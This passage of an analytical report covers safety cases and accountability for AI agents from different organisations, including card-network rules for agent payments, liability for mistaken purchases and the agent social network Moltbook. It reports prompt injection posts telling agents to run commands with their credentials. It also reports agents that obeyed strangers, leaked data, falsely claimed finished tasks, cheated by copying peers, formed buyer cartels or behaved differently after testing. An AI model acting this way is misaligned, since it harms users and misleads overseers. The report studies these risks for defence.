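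Some controls would work automatically, such as a limit on how fast agents can use up a shared resource. Reid and colleagues would hide what triggers these controls from participants so that agents cannot exploit it. Secrecy would also help with the two firms' security agents, because an attacker would not know how many rounds of blocking would switch off the defences. But a deployer can hardly rely on a limit in its own safety case if it does not know when the limit applies.

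### Who would sign the safety case

The framework does not say who must argue that AI systems from different developers are safe together. It prescribes no specific controls and makes no policy recommendations. Each deploying organisation decides which controls it needs and whether they make the system safe enough to use. Reid and colleagues also want an identifiable party to answer for every agent. Twenty organisations could do all of this for their own agents without anyone arguing that the agents are safe together.

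An organisation that sets the terms for the others is the natural one to argue that their agents are safe together. The operator of a marketplace for gloves could run joint tests, see both sides of each negotiation and refuse entry to an agent. Its safety case might claim that a stalled negotiation will not leave a hospital without gloves, because every supplier would then ship a box at a published price. Each supplier would sign a guarantee that its agent follows this rule, and each hospital would guarantee that it reports its stock correctly. The operator would sign the claim about the combined system.

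Where the members write the rules themselves, they would have to appoint one member to argue that their systems are safe together, much as the operators of a rig and a platform choose a lead duty holder. A hospital in this role would be in a weaker position than a marketplace operator, because its competitors might not let it see their records.

Developers have no clear place in either arrangement, because the framework mostly divides controls between the deployers and whoever runs the shared rules. An agreement could require members to disclose which model they use, which would show whether half the market depends on the same one. But a supplier cannot promise that a developer will leave its model unchanged, so the supplier would need a contract with the developer that guarantees notice of changes or continued access to the old version.

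Reid and colleagues also leave out failures in which people break the rules they agreed to, which is a serious omission for a safety case. In the bedding negotiation, a developer could profit by quietly dropping worst-case testing, so the operator would have to explain how it would catch one that did.

### Card payments by agents

Card networks already do much of the work of a convenor under the framework, which is a body that sets common rules and can enforce them. Visa and Mastercard write rules for banks and merchants, keep records of payments and can exclude companies. Both now have programmes for purchases by AI agents, though the amounts spent are probably still small. PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026) reported in September that people had begun to use AI to shop but not yet to pay.

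Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), a guide from a company that helps merchants fight disputed charges, describes Visa's rules of October 2026. They work roughly as follows:

1. A company that wants its agents to make payments registers with Visa. Before an agent stores a card, the company checks the cardholder's identity and consent.
2. The cardholder sets criteria for the purchase, and the instruction has an expiry date.
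3. The agent buys only within those criteria and pays with a token, a stand-in for the card number.
4. A confirmation of the order stays available for at least 120 days.

Visa can remove an agent provider from the programme. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by the American law firm FBT Gibbons, points out that Mastercard's public processing rules do not mention agents. But Mastercard's Agent Pay programme ties payment tokens to registered agents. Mastercard's *Agentic commerce framework* adds a record of what the shopper wanted, including the basket, the spending limit and how long the permission lasts.

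Google's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, or AP2, is a technical standard, not a payment network. It produces a "checkout mandate" for what the agent is buying and a linked "payment mandate" for the money, each with a receipt, which the parties can use as evidence in a dispute. These records are meant to help payment networks decide who is liable; the protocol does not decide this itself. PayPal describes accountability under the protocol as resting with parties such as the user, the merchant or the bank that issued the card, and not with the agent.

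Reid and colleagues list Agent Pay among systems for open environments, even though the network has many rules. Those rules cover the payment but not the bargaining before it, so a shopper's agent and a shop's agent may have no common rules about what they must disclose or when they must involve a person.

### Who pays for the wrong filter

FBT Gibbons gives the example of a shopper who asks an agent for a replacement filter and gets the wrong one at twice the price. Chargeflow's guide suggests that who bears the loss depends on how the agent paid and what the shopper says about it.

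| What happened | Who normally bears the loss |
|---|---|
| The shopper says she never authorised the purchase, and a registered agent paid with a token | The bank that issued her card |
| The shopper says she never authorised the purchase, and the agent entered her card details at an ordinary checkout | The merchant |
| The shopper accepts that the agent acted for her but says it bought the wrong filter | The merchant, unless it can show that the order matched her instructions and its own listing |
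| A registered agent made a mistake with an eligible American Express card | Not the shopper, but American Express has not said what happens to the merchant |
| The agent paid in stablecoins, a kind of digital currency | The shopper, unless a contract says otherwise |

Shoppers are worst off with stablecoins because one protocol designed for agents settles stablecoin payments instantly and gives nobody a right to reverse them, as FBT Gibbons explains.

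One of Visa's rules seems to make the shopper bear the loss with an ordinary card too. It makes cardholders responsible for anything a registered provider's agent does, as if they had made the payment themselves. But Visa has no separate procedure for disputes about agents and does not say how a bank should weigh this rule.

Tang (2026) explains in *Authorizing Agentic Payments* that American credit card law lets a shopper dispute goods she did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. The bank must refund her after a reasonable investigation, and in practice the merchant loses the money. She has less protection when she pays straight from her bank account. Once she has given an agent her credentials, the law presumes she authorised the payment, even if the agent went beyond her instructions.

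The agent's provider does not normally pay in any of these cases. The shopper could sue it for breach of contract, and a large merchant might pass the cost on to it by contract, but no network rule makes it liable. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, which launched in November 2026, asks users to approve each purchase with a check such as Face ID. Under its terms, OpenAI does not fund refunds unless the law requires it. The provider therefore has little financial reason to prevent mistakes by improving its agent, while a small shop that followed the agent's instructions may lose the sale.

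Signed records would settle some disputes, because they show whether the shopper set a limit of $30 and whether the agent exceeded it. But Stone (2026), in *ADRP*, a proposed protocol for disputes between agents, points out that a record can prove what an agent did without proving that it did what the user wanted. In Tang's example, an agent books a connecting flight that leaves only one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The ticket is useless, but the record would show that it met every condition the traveller set.

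PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) describes how the bank that handles the dispute may not see the consumer's instructions to the agent. TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed* notes that the public dispute guides of Visa and Mastercard have no field for them.

Some harm from interactions between agents would produce no disputed payment. PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) describes purchasing agents that work for different buyers and agree to pay suppliers no more than a set amount. Every payment could carry a valid signature and stay within the buyer's instructions while the suppliers lost money to a cartel.

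### What a payment network could find out

A card network handles far more purchases than any single shop or shopper. Suppose one company's shopping agent places 100,000 orders a month at 5,000 shops, and 3% of them end in a dispute. That makes 3,000 disputes, or fewer than one per shop on average. In the United States, Visa's monitoring programme normally starts to act against a merchant when its fraud reports and disputes reach 1.5% of sales and at least 1,500 a month. The agent's disputes would not bring any shop near this level, although the agent's own dispute rate is twice the 1.5% threshold. Since registered agents identify themselves, Visa could apply a similar test to each provider.

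Visa has also begun to test models, and in November 2026 it published results for 22 models from 12 laboratories on 15 shopping tasks, such as choosing a television for a customer who has not mentioned everything that matters (Visa, 2026). The models failed 42.8% of their attempts overall. The best model passed 82.2% and the worst 28.9%. A platform operator can evidently compare many developers' models in one test. But these tasks mainly measured how well a model understood its customer, and a joint evaluation would also have to test it against agents that work for sellers.

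Public bodies are working on some of the common parts. NIST, the American standards agency, started an initiative on AI agents in February 2026 that covers how agents work together and prove their identity. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from January 2026, advises organisations to limit an agent's powers beforehand and make people accountable for what it does. Reid and colleagues cite that framework for two of their own controls, which are tagging data with its origin so that investigators can trace a malicious instruction, and mapping which data crosses organisational boundaries. Both efforts are voluntary. They could make two companies' logs compatible, but they do not require anyone to argue that the companies' agents are safe together.

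### Moltbook and other places without common rules

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post and reply to one another. Reid and colleagues cite a risk assessment that found 506 prompt injection attempts there in 72 hours, including 60 copies of the same post from one source. These posts address AI agents directly and may tell them to promote another post, follow an account or run a command with their own credentials. The figure does not show how many agents obeyed.

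An agent that obeyed the instructions could pass them on to agents at other companies, and each company might notice only one slightly odd action. Checking each post once would not have been enough, because a security flaw let anyone edit existing posts without logging in.

Moltbook also had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind them, or roughly one for every 88 agents. If agents rated one another and every rating counted equally, a person with 88 agents could submit 88 fake favourable ratings. The site's operator was a potential convenor and could have checked identities and filtered posts, as a marketplace might.

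*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira and colleagues, 2026) studied similar dangers in a laboratory. The agents had email accounts, a chat service, file storage and lasting memory, and 20 AI researchers interacted with them for two weeks, sometimes with hostile intent. Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners and disclosed sensitive information, and unsafe practices spread from one agent to another. In several cases, agents reported finishing tasks that they had not finished. The study describes 11 cases and does not estimate how often such failures happen.

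Cheating might spread in the same way, since some of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face used their peers' behaviour to justify carrying on. If so, a developer that tested an agent alone could truthfully report that it rarely cheats, but the report would be a poor guide to how the agent behaves in a group. Dispute rules might not be enough either, because agents that see a fraudulent claim could get the idea from it even if the marketplace refuses it. The marketplace might therefore have to hide the claim as well. But the OpenAI agents all came from one developer, and agents that work for rival companies might not copy one another so readily.

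Reid and colleagues give deployers two ways to handle open environments. One is to restrict the agent to a narrow job. A shop's agent that can only answer product questions can do little harm no matter who contacts it, so the shop can make a safety case without knowing anything about the other party. An agent that negotiates contracts needs more freedom than this approach allows.

The other way is to deal only with agents that follow the same voluntary standards, but the necessary systems barely exist. Technical standards for credentials are ready, but no widely trusted body issues credentials to agents. Such a body could work like Let's Encrypt, a free service that issues security certificates to websites. Reid and colleagues think a standards body with government funding may be best placed to set it up.

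Operators would also need to cooperate in emergencies. An exchange can halt its own trading, but no single operator could stop a failure that spread across several platforms. It is also unclear whether the law would protect an operator that tried to stop one.

### Objections to sharing the work

When many organisations share a duty, each may leave it to the others. The best solution is to divide the work into claims and give each claim one signatory. In the glove marketplace, a supplier that broke its guarantee could not blame the hospital, and an operator that had never tested the agents together could not blame the supplier. But such a division can easily leave someone out. The card networks set out which records a provider must keep, but no network rule makes the provider pay when its agent buys the wrong thing.

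A neutral tester can watch how agents behave without seeing their code or instructions. This may answer another objection, that rivals will not open their agents to one another. In a 2025 trial by the payment network Swift, 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. Cryptographic methods can also let a buyer's agent prove that it has enough money without revealing its balance.

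These methods do not fully answer the objection, because the framework would share joint test results among members, and a seller would see from them whether a hospital's agent usually gives way. As with the petrol stations, it would be safer to tell each member only whether its assumptions hold. An agent might also behave well in the test and differently afterwards, so the tester would have to keep comparing the test results with records of real deals.

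The operator's own interests are harder to deal with. Visa earns money when people make payments, and PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that Visa expects the number of its AI partners, nearly 50, to double within months. Such an operator has a reason to write a generous safety case and to keep a popular agent on its network.

A network operator such as Visa also has a reason to be careful, because shoppers who get the wrong goods may stop using agents. Visa has published a test that the models failed almost half the time. But this incentive applies mainly to harm that users notice. A shopper who pays slightly too much in every deal keeps using the network, and so do buyers whose agents have formed a cartel. A regulator would have to review the operator's safety case for such harm, and would need the raw payment records and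 test results, because the operator could otherwise choose which ones to show.
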